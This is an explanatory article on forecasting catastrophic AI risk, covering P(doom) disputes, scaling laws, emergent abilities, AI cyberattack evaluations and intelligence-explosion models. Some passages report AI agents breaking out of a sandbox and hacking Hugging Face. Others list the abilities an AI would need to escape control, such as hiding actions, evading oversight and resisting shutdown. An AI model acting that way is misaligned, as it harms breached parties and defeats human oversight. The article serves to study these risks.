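# Forecasting catastrophic risk from AI when its development is hard to predict

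## What must be known before a catastrophic risk counts as established

Forecasting catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence means estimating how likely it is that future AI systems will cause, or help people cause, destruction on a global scale. Here, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within a few years, unless a study defines it otherwise. Human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI are separate outcomes. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable. The subject is contentious mainly because current knowledge of AI systems is a weak basis for predicting what they will do or become. Published estimates run from below 1% to above 99%, and there is no agreed method for deciding between them.

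The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He called the risk from existing models low, so his estimate concerned systems that nobody had built yet, and GDN Online noted that he did not explain how they would wipe people out.

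Critics went for the number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, and Gold finds nothing similar behind a forecast of extinction by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure a hunch with a percent sign, and contrasted it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of aviation records. (Shendruk also restated Hubinger's figure as a forecast for 2030, which cuts about six years off his horizon. Numbers of this sort lose their conditions quickly as they travel.)

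Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, supported the 10% figure but did not claim a method for it either. He told the BBC that it was "not unreasonable" and also, as Harford (2026) relates in *The problem with P(doom)*, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), suggested that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft.

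### Possible, probable enough, and shown

Much of the quarrel comes from running together claims that need different kinds of support.

A catastrophe is *possible* if there is a coherent path to it that contradicts nothing known. Most of the critics accept that AI could cause one; Gold writes that AI of course poses serious risks. The computer scientist Cal Newport is a partial exception. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that programs built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own, though he expects them to do a great deal of damage without superintelligence. Possibility is a low standard in any case, since an alien invasion also meets it and governments do not plan for one.

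Whether the probability is *large enough to matter* depends on the stakes as well as the odds. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, which is 0.001 times a world population of about 8.2 billion. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Even if Hubinger's estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still far outweigh most things that governments spend money on. If it were a million times too high, the expected toll would be about 820 deaths, and AI would rank among ordinary hazards. The multiplication cannot show how large the probability actually is, and Gowers says he does not know how worried to be.

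A probability has been *shown* when the person stating it can give reasons that a sceptic would have to accept. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine that they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Anyone would ask for evidence. They know of only three ways to justify such a figure: point to how often similar things have happened, deduce it from a trusted model of the process, or ask for trust in the forecaster's judgment. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI, and conclude that estimates of its probability should not guide public policy.

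If the evidence needed to support a 10% estimate of catastrophe is missing, a confident estimate of 0.1% is unsupported too, because it needs the same evidence. A lack of proof therefore doesn't show that the risk is small. People make the opposite mistake just as often, treating the severity of a catastrophe as evidence that it is likely, when severity is only a reason to examine the probability carefully.

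Gold wants insiders to warn people without inventing figures, but anyone who calls a risk serious enough to act on has still judged that it exceeds some threshold, even without saying what the threshold is. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades studying forecasters, pressed them for numbers and deadlines because a warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis can hardly turn out wrong. A forecaster who gives a figure can at least be corrected, provided that somebody can say what the figure covers.

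### From capability to harm

What would a full estimate have to cover? Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe two jobs: setting out the causal steps from a hazard (the source of a risk) to a harm (the damage that occurs), and attaching a likelihood and a severity to those steps. For AI the steps fall into five links. Systems must have certain capabilities (C), they must tend to use them harmfully (T), someone must deploy them in a way that leaves room for the tendency (D), society must fail to stop the process in time (F), and the damage must reach catastrophic scale (H). The probability of one such route is

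P(C) × P(T given C) × P(D given C and T) × P(F given C, T and D) × P(H given all the rest)

Modest differences in the probability assigned to each step compound when the steps are multiplied together. With five steps, a probability of 90% for each gives an overall probability of 59%, while 60% gives about 8% and 30% gives 0.24%. These figures are only an illustration, and a complete estimate would also add up separate routes to catastrophe. For example, if terrorists use an AI system to design a pathogen, the system only has to comply and needs no harmful tendency of its own.

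The first question is whether AI will become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that before AI systems could escape human control, they would still have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. No one knows when these abilities will arrive, or whether they will arrive together. Hubinger worries that AI will soon improve itself quickly, which is the step Newport doubts. Tests of present models can't settle the risk on their own because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, just as a chemical's toxicity is only an input to an estimate of how many people it will poison.

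A system that can do something harmful may never do it, and tendencies are harder to establish than abilities. Developers make a modern AI model by fitting an enormous number of internal values to data, rather than by assembling parts whose function they know, so they cannot predict from its design how it will act. They can observe it in the laboratory, but Touzet and colleagues doubt that this will make them certain how it will behave in other settings or among other AI systems.

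Deployment depends on human choices, many of which nobody has made yet. Newport describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that gets the next step towards a goal from a language model, carries it out, and repeats. He reports that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incident. He fears agents that have hacking tools, a model stripped of its refusals, few checks on what they may execute, and days to run unsupervised. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. How many dangerous agents companies will run, and with what permissions, depends on commerce and competition as much as on technology.

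The risk also depends on society's response, which the forecast itself can change. *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (PinkNews, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to pace development deliberately. Pressure from investors and rival developers pushes the other way. If a warning of 10% frightens legislators into adopting effective controls, the risk falls and the warning looks wrong afterwards. For an estimate to be useful, the forecaster should therefore say whether it assumes present policy or includes the reaction to the forecast, which Hubinger did not do.

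The harm must also be specified. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula, R = H × E × V, in which risk is the probability of a hazard times the value exposed to it times the vulnerability of what is exposed. He accepts that the exposure is at most every human life from some date onward. But he objects that "AI" is far too vague a name for a hazard, and he questions what outcome could be similarly bad to extinction, a phrase he takes from another Anthropic researcher's post. Such vagueness affects probability estimates too. Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that he *expects* people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people *could* then die. His forecast is conditional on their building it that way, and a single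 P(doom) doesn't show that he is much firmer about the loss of control than about the deaths.

### Kinds of ignorance

The unknowns in this chain are of different types. While a fair die is in the air, nobody can predict the result with better than one-in-six odds. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from randomness in the process itself. Once the die has landed under a cup, the result is fixed, but the players don't know it. Their uncertainty is now *epistemic*, and lifting the cup would end it. Touzet and colleagues hold that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic, because the historical record is short, outsiders lack access to the models, and the models are opaque even to their makers. Research could in principle reduce this uncertainty, but they expect much of it to last as long as developers build AI the way they do now.

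Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. Parents trying to pick the best training for a newborn's working life in the 2050s face this problem. They may differ on which occupations will exist, what will drive the change, and how likely any outcome is, whereas players who cannot see a die still agree that each face has a one-in-six chance. Hubinger and Newport are in much the same position as these parents. They disagree about a percentage only because they disagree about what sort of process AI development is.

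Where records exist, forecasters can estimate a risk by counting past cases. A car insurer looks at past drivers in the same city, perhaps narrowed down by age and type of car. Those drivers are the *reference class*. If 4 in every 100 of them had an accident last year, the *base rate* is 4%. Choosing the class always involves some judgment, but for car accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, switching between datasets might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Superintelligence has no such reference class, because we have no records of past civilisations that built it.

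Without a frequency or an accepted model, a forecaster can only give a *subjective probability*, a number for a person's degree of confidence. A woman who is 80% sure that her brother will be late for dinner may have excellent grounds, but a stranger cannot recompute her figure. Hubinger's 10% is also a subjective probability, and he presented it as one with the words "I personally think".

An outsider can check how reliable a forecaster is by measuring *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which a weather presenter announced a 70% chance of rain, she is well calibrated at that level. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, achieve their calibration on questions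 with short horizons, similar past events and chances to correct course. No comparable set of predictions exists for P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe.

### Grading a forecast

Scoring rules turn the same idea into a grade. Let p be the stated probability, and let o equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

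Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score as written here, though some forecasting sites flip the sign. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the logarithmic score is −ln(0.7) ≈ 0.36. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.7² = 0.49 and −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.20. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 and 0.69 whether or not it rains. Judges average the scores over many questions.

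Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The rules differ most for probabilities near 0 or 1. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

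Tetlock's method was to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If people are still alive in September 2036, a forecast that put the risk at 10% will earn a Brier score of 0.01, and one that put it at 0.1% will earn 0.000001. Both are close to the perfect score of zero, and one outcome isn't enough to show whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky.

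### The asteroid comparison

It would be wrong to conclude that nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Scientists do it for asteroid impacts, a case that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as the exception among threats to human survival. No one has recorded an impact that threatened civilisation, but there are observations of thousands of small ones. Plotted by energy, they show that larger impacts are rarer in a regular way, roughly

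N(E) = a × E^(−b)

where N(E) is the yearly number of impacts with energy above E, and a and b are constants fitted to the observations. If b were exactly 1, impacts above a thousand times a given energy would come a thousand times less often. Researchers extend the curve to sizes that nobody has seen, work out from physics how much energy would cause a global catastrophe, and read off the frequency. The extrapolation is trustworthy because rocks of every size move under the same laws, and because no asteroid changes course on hearing the forecast.

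AI also causes small incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, holds more than 1,600 of them, according to Shendruk. In one, scammers used a fake video of Canada's prime minister to take nearly a million dollars from an 86-year-old woman. Harford describes a project that tries to use such evidence, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves Tetlock. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses of increasing size, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are observable and might provide some evidence about the larger ones.

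Small incidents can help forecast a catastrophe only as far as the same process produces both. A fraud needs a convincing fake and a victim who believes it. Losing control of a superintelligent system would require abilities that no current model has, and would also depend on decisions by companies and governments, which are responding to the smaller incidents. The Hugging Face break-in is more plausibly a small case of the same process, because it involved agents escaping their limits without instructions to attack anyone in particular. But nobody has a fitted curve, or a physical law to support one, for extrapolating from an intrusion into one company's servers to the death of a tenth of humanity.

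## Predicting what a new AI model will be able to do

AI developers have one fitted curve that extrapolates well, but it predicts a model's error, not its abilities. A language model trains by predicting the next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Its error, or *loss*, is its average logarithmic score, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many researchers quote *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

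The loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, and it follows a power law. Researchers call such a curve a *scaling law*. For computation alone, a common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. L₀ is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

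With made-up constants L₀ = 1.5, a = 1 and b = 0.1, and C measured in multiples of a small test run, the test run has a loss of 2.50. Ten times the computation reduces the loss to 2.29, a hundred times to 2.13, and a thousand times to 2.00. A developer who had trained the first three models could forecast the loss of the fourth before training it. The gains shrink from 0.21 to 0.16 to 0.13 because each tenfold increase in computation removes about a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and L₀.

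The curve for asteroid impacts is also a power law, but physicists can use the energy of an impact to estimate the damage. Nobody has an equivalent theory for predicting what the model can do from a loss of 2.00.

### How a smooth curve produces a sudden ability

Suppose that a task needs k correct steps in a row, and that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

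P(success) = p^k

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Someone who gives the 50-step task to models that get each step right 80% or 90% of the time will see almost nothing but failures, and could reasonably report that AI can't do it. Models that get each step right 99% of the time succeed at the whole task more often than not, even though the reliability of each step rose gradually.

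This arithmetic was behind much of the dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which models below a certain size show no trend or score close to chance, which leaves a forecaster with nothing to extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps disappear if the researcher measures performance differently. In the example above, that would mean grading p instead of p^k. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes later evidence that partly supports each side. A change of measure smooths out some jumps, but a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found others that remained "stubbornly emergent".

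The success rate per step is a smoother measure, but it is of limited help in forecasting harm because the harm depends on completing the whole task. An intruder who gets through 45 of the 50 steps needed to reach a company's servers has not reached them. Converting the per-step rate, p, to the success rate on all k steps, p^k, magnifies any error. If a forecaster predicts that a model will get 97% of steps right and the true figure is 98%, the per-step forecast is only 1% too low. The predicted success rate on 50 steps is then 22% instead of 36%, or about 40% too low.

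The formula p^k also simplifies real tasks. An AI agent that notices a mistake can go back and try again, which makes long tasks easier than p^k implies. But a model that cannot do one of the steps at all will fail the task, however reliable it is at the rest. For most tasks that would matter in a catastrophe, no one knows k or p in advance.

### How often abilities follow the loss

Lourie and colleagues checked how common the well-behaved cases are. They went back to 46 tasks on which an earlier team, Gadre and colleagues, had tested language models in 2024. The tasks came from widely used tests of reading, common sense and reasoning. In the best case, a model's score on a task is a straight-line function of its exponentiated loss:

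y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on a fixed sample of text, and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each task. If the line holds for small models, a developer can extend it to large ones.

It held for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. The other 28 were irregular. On some, models got worse as their loss improved, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, the score changed direction partway, varied so much that a fitted line was of little use, or showed no trend. Others were breakthrough tasks, where the score follows an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning, much as in the 50-step example.

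Performance on a task may scale predictably in one laboratory but not in another. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a separate study by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of them showed visibly different trends there. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one team's results rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The teams' setups differed in the number of answer choices, among other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

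Even the choice of text for measuring the loss matters. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on ordinary web text, models trained on two different collections of data fell on the same curve for one commonsense test, but when they used computer code instead, one of the collections looked much better than the other.

The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and one set of models, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts of AI abilities. The largest models in the comparison study had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better techniques may overcome the problem. Still, they establish that a forecaster has to show that a given ability scales predictably before relying on it to do so. For a dangerous ability that no model yet has, there is no data that could show this.

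### Better forecasts, and how far they reach

Some approaches do better by forecasting scores through a proxy. Models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores, so loss predicts scores more reliably than size or computation does. Some teams, including the developers of Meta's Llama 3, first predict the loss on the particular task and then convert it into a score.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high the best models score for a given amount of pretraining computation, rather than predicting a typical score. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Before releasing the model, developers also put it through *post-training*, which includes learning from example answers and *reinforcement learning*, where the model tries tasks and the developer's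 software rewards success. Because post-training varies, two models with the same pretraining can end up with very different abilities. Zhang and colleagues used results from about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks, and for each benchmark fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores.

They then tested each curve on models that came out in the following months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the limit estimated from older ones. For a budget of 10^24 arithmetic operations, the estimated limit was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

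These errors are small, but the test was easy. Each curve predicted only the next three months or so, and only for amounts of computation that earlier models had already covered. A crude baseline that ignored computation had an average calibration error of 3.6%, against 2.2% for the curve. Much of the accuracy therefore came from benchmark scores changing little in three months. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a new kind of training recipe could raise the limit at any level of computation. Their method would detect this only afterwards, when too many new models scored above the curve.

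Scores on exam-like benchmarks also don't measure how well a model works by itself. To measure that, researchers often use a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI agent completes at a set success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training computation, and the relationship was the same in both families although their training methods differed. The paper's theoretical model implies that if computation grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast. This forecast is testable, but it rests on two families of fairly modest models and on the assumption that developers keep improving their methods in step with their computation.

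### When the loss departed from its trend

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of the loss, which showed that the loss was less predictable than its reputation suggested. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted rival laboratories to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress and eventually to agree on limits based partly on it.

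Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. In terms of perplexity, the rate of improvement rose from about 2% a year to about 14%.

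A single scaling law would instead suggest that if a developer multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, each year's drop in loss will be smaller than the last, as in the example where the drops fell from 0.21 to 0.16 to 0.13. To keep the drops from shrinking, the developer would have to multiply its computation by a larger factor each year.

The explanation is that a scaling law applies to one *recipe*, meaning a particular model design, data mix and training procedure. The constants a, b and L₀ are fitted to that recipe, and a better recipe has a different curve. If the developer in the example finds a recipe that makes each unit of computation ten times as effective before training the fourth model, that model reaches a loss of 1.90 instead of 2.00. The old recipe would have needed 10,000 units to do the same. The loss falls by 0.23 that year, where the old curve predicted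 0.13. Both curves are still correct for their own recipes, but anyone who drew a line through one model per year would see progress speed up.

Improvements in AI methods are large and hard to measure. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. At 8 months, a year of better methods has the same effect as 2.8 times as much computation, and at the ends of the interval the multiple is 64 or 1.5. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* put the multiple at about 3.5 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers ten times or more a year possible, and notes that dropping some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost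 tenfold.

Experiments could narrow down how fast training is becoming more efficient, but the affordable ones are small. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with publicly known recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found a 12-fold gain in efficiency from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below most other estimates.

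Scale may explain part of the gap. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many improvements help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. He gives a hypothetical example of a design that reduces the computation needed by 10% at one scale and by 75% at a scale 100,000 times larger. A forecaster who judged that design by a small experiment would greatly underestimate its benefit in large training runs.

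The cause of OpenAI's faster progress in early 2026 is still disputed. One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary one: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and when it fixed the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary research and unused computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. This account also makes the factor of seven less surprising, since the earlier rate was so low partly because OpenAI lacked a successful large training run. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If gw is right, the fast rate should not last, because OpenAI can clear the backlog only once.

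Some of the break could also be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a worry that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but adds that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The sample is also all code, and Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on code can change which models look better.

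### Loss and ability moving apart

Loss has not been a reliable guide to the abilities of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The improvement came from post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

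Capabilities began improving faster in the middle of that flat stretch. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index of general capability rose by 90%, around the time *reasoning models* appeared. These models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke its trend, while Epoch's index and another measure of capability did not. METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, which a score for predicting one token at a time would not capture.

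New training techniques can also reach different companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the capability trend by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no sign of a change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps because of the same technique, so the two doublings do not combine into a fourfold speed-up for the industry's best models.

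Loss is still useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of a 2020 paper that helped establish scaling laws. He writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

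*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists further problems named in Pachocki's post. Loss has no clear connection to the evaluations that people can act on, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could build an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite because it would give that letter zero probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

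### A dangerous ability that outran its forecasts

Dangerous abilities matter most for catastrophic risk, and the one with the best public record is computer hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out simulated cyberattacks. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon for these tasks was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which multiplies the time horizon by 5.9 in a year. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump when The Decoder published *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

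In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. GPT-5.5 soon did the same and averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these skills were a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer could produce a dangerous ability without intending to, and a forecaster could not rule one out from what the developer was trying to build.

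AISI later built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every run they completed, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), all 12 of the model's attempts succeeded. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computation. The jump from no successes to all successes within a few model releases is what the p^k formula produces for a long task, but a new training recipe could also have produced it. The published results are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

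The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore don't show how likely an attack is to succeed against a real company that is defending itself. Measured ability also depends on how much computation a tester lets the model use while it works. AISI has found that raising the limit on computation changes both the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

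Even so, few people were better placed than the test's designers to guess how long it would last. They had made Zero Energy harder after seeing their own estimates overtaken earlier in the year. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI still expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

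## Predicting the pace of progress when AI helps to build AI

Anyone who extends a trend in AI abilities assumes that the causes of past progress will continue at a similar rate. That assumption weakens as AI takes over part of the research, because each improvement in AI then brings the next one sooner. AI companies have already started to automate their research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In the extreme case, called an *intelligence explosion*, AI compresses years of advances into months or less.

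### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do when running it. A common model of the feedback loop is

dS/dt = c × S^r

where dS/dt is the speed at which S improves and c is a constant. The exponent r sets how strongly that speed depends on the level already reached. Dividing both sides by S gives the relative growth rate, c × S^(r−1). When r is exactly 1, S drops out and the software improves by a constant percentage each year, which is exponential growth. When r is below 1 the percentage shrinks as S rises, and when r is above 1 it grows.

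Suppose that S starts at 1 and that c is 0.69 a year, which makes S double every year if r is 1.

| r | First doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Time for S to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 months | 45 months | 21.6 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 3 months | 5.4 years |

With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so fast that S becomes infinite after 7.2 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Researchers expect the equation to describe progress well for a while and then to fail when progress meets some limit.

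The three cases look almost the same at first. After two years, S has reached 3.4, 4.0 or 5.1, and errors in measuring AI progress could easily hide differences of that size. But software becomes a thousand times better 16 years earlier in the fastest case than in the slowest.

### Why the data leave r open

Economists derive r from two opposing effects. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they get in one another's way and duplicate work, so output grows as the workforce raised to a power λ (lambda) of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as a field advances, and β (beta) measures how quickly. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of S also doubles the AI workforce. Ord shows that the exponent is then

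r = 1 + λ − β

Take λ = 0.7, which means that twice the workforce produces 62% more. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress runs away. If β is 0.9, r is 0.8 and relative growth slows down. (Confusingly, many papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does. The ratio passes 1 at the same point as the exponent, but its other values differ. In these two cases it would be 1.4 and 0.78.)

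Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio from the history of three branches of AI research. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. If the ratio stayed that high after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

However, the ranges around those central estimates include values both above and below 1, and *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains why more of the same data may not narrow them. Researchers need to measure the inputs and outputs of AI research, but they can measure neither well. Counting published papers misses ideas from other fields, and counting one laboratory's staff and computers leaves out what the laboratory learned from outsiders.

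How much computation experiments would need is also unknown. The limited data suggest that software progress alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether they must mixed, since small experiments only sometimes predict the results of large runs. They also have little or no direct evidence on how much progress would slow because of tasks that resist automation or because of training runs, which can last three months or more.

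### Biological anchors

Most attempts to predict when AI will reach a milestone have started from computation. The best-known early one is *biological anchors*, a model that Ajeya Cotra published in draft in 2020 while working at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

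Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, using biology to set the range. A human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a person reaches adulthood in about 10^9 seconds, so one anchor was 10^24 operations. The highest anchor, about 10^41, was the computation that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Other anchors lay between these, and she gave each a weight. She then projected how fast methods would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much a developer would spend, to find the year when a developer could afford enough computation. Her median estimate was around 2050.

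The input that went most clearly wrong was the rate at which methods improve, even though the anchors look weaker because they differ by a factor of 10^17. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. Only one study of the question existed in 2020, and Cotra chose a more cautious figure than its result.

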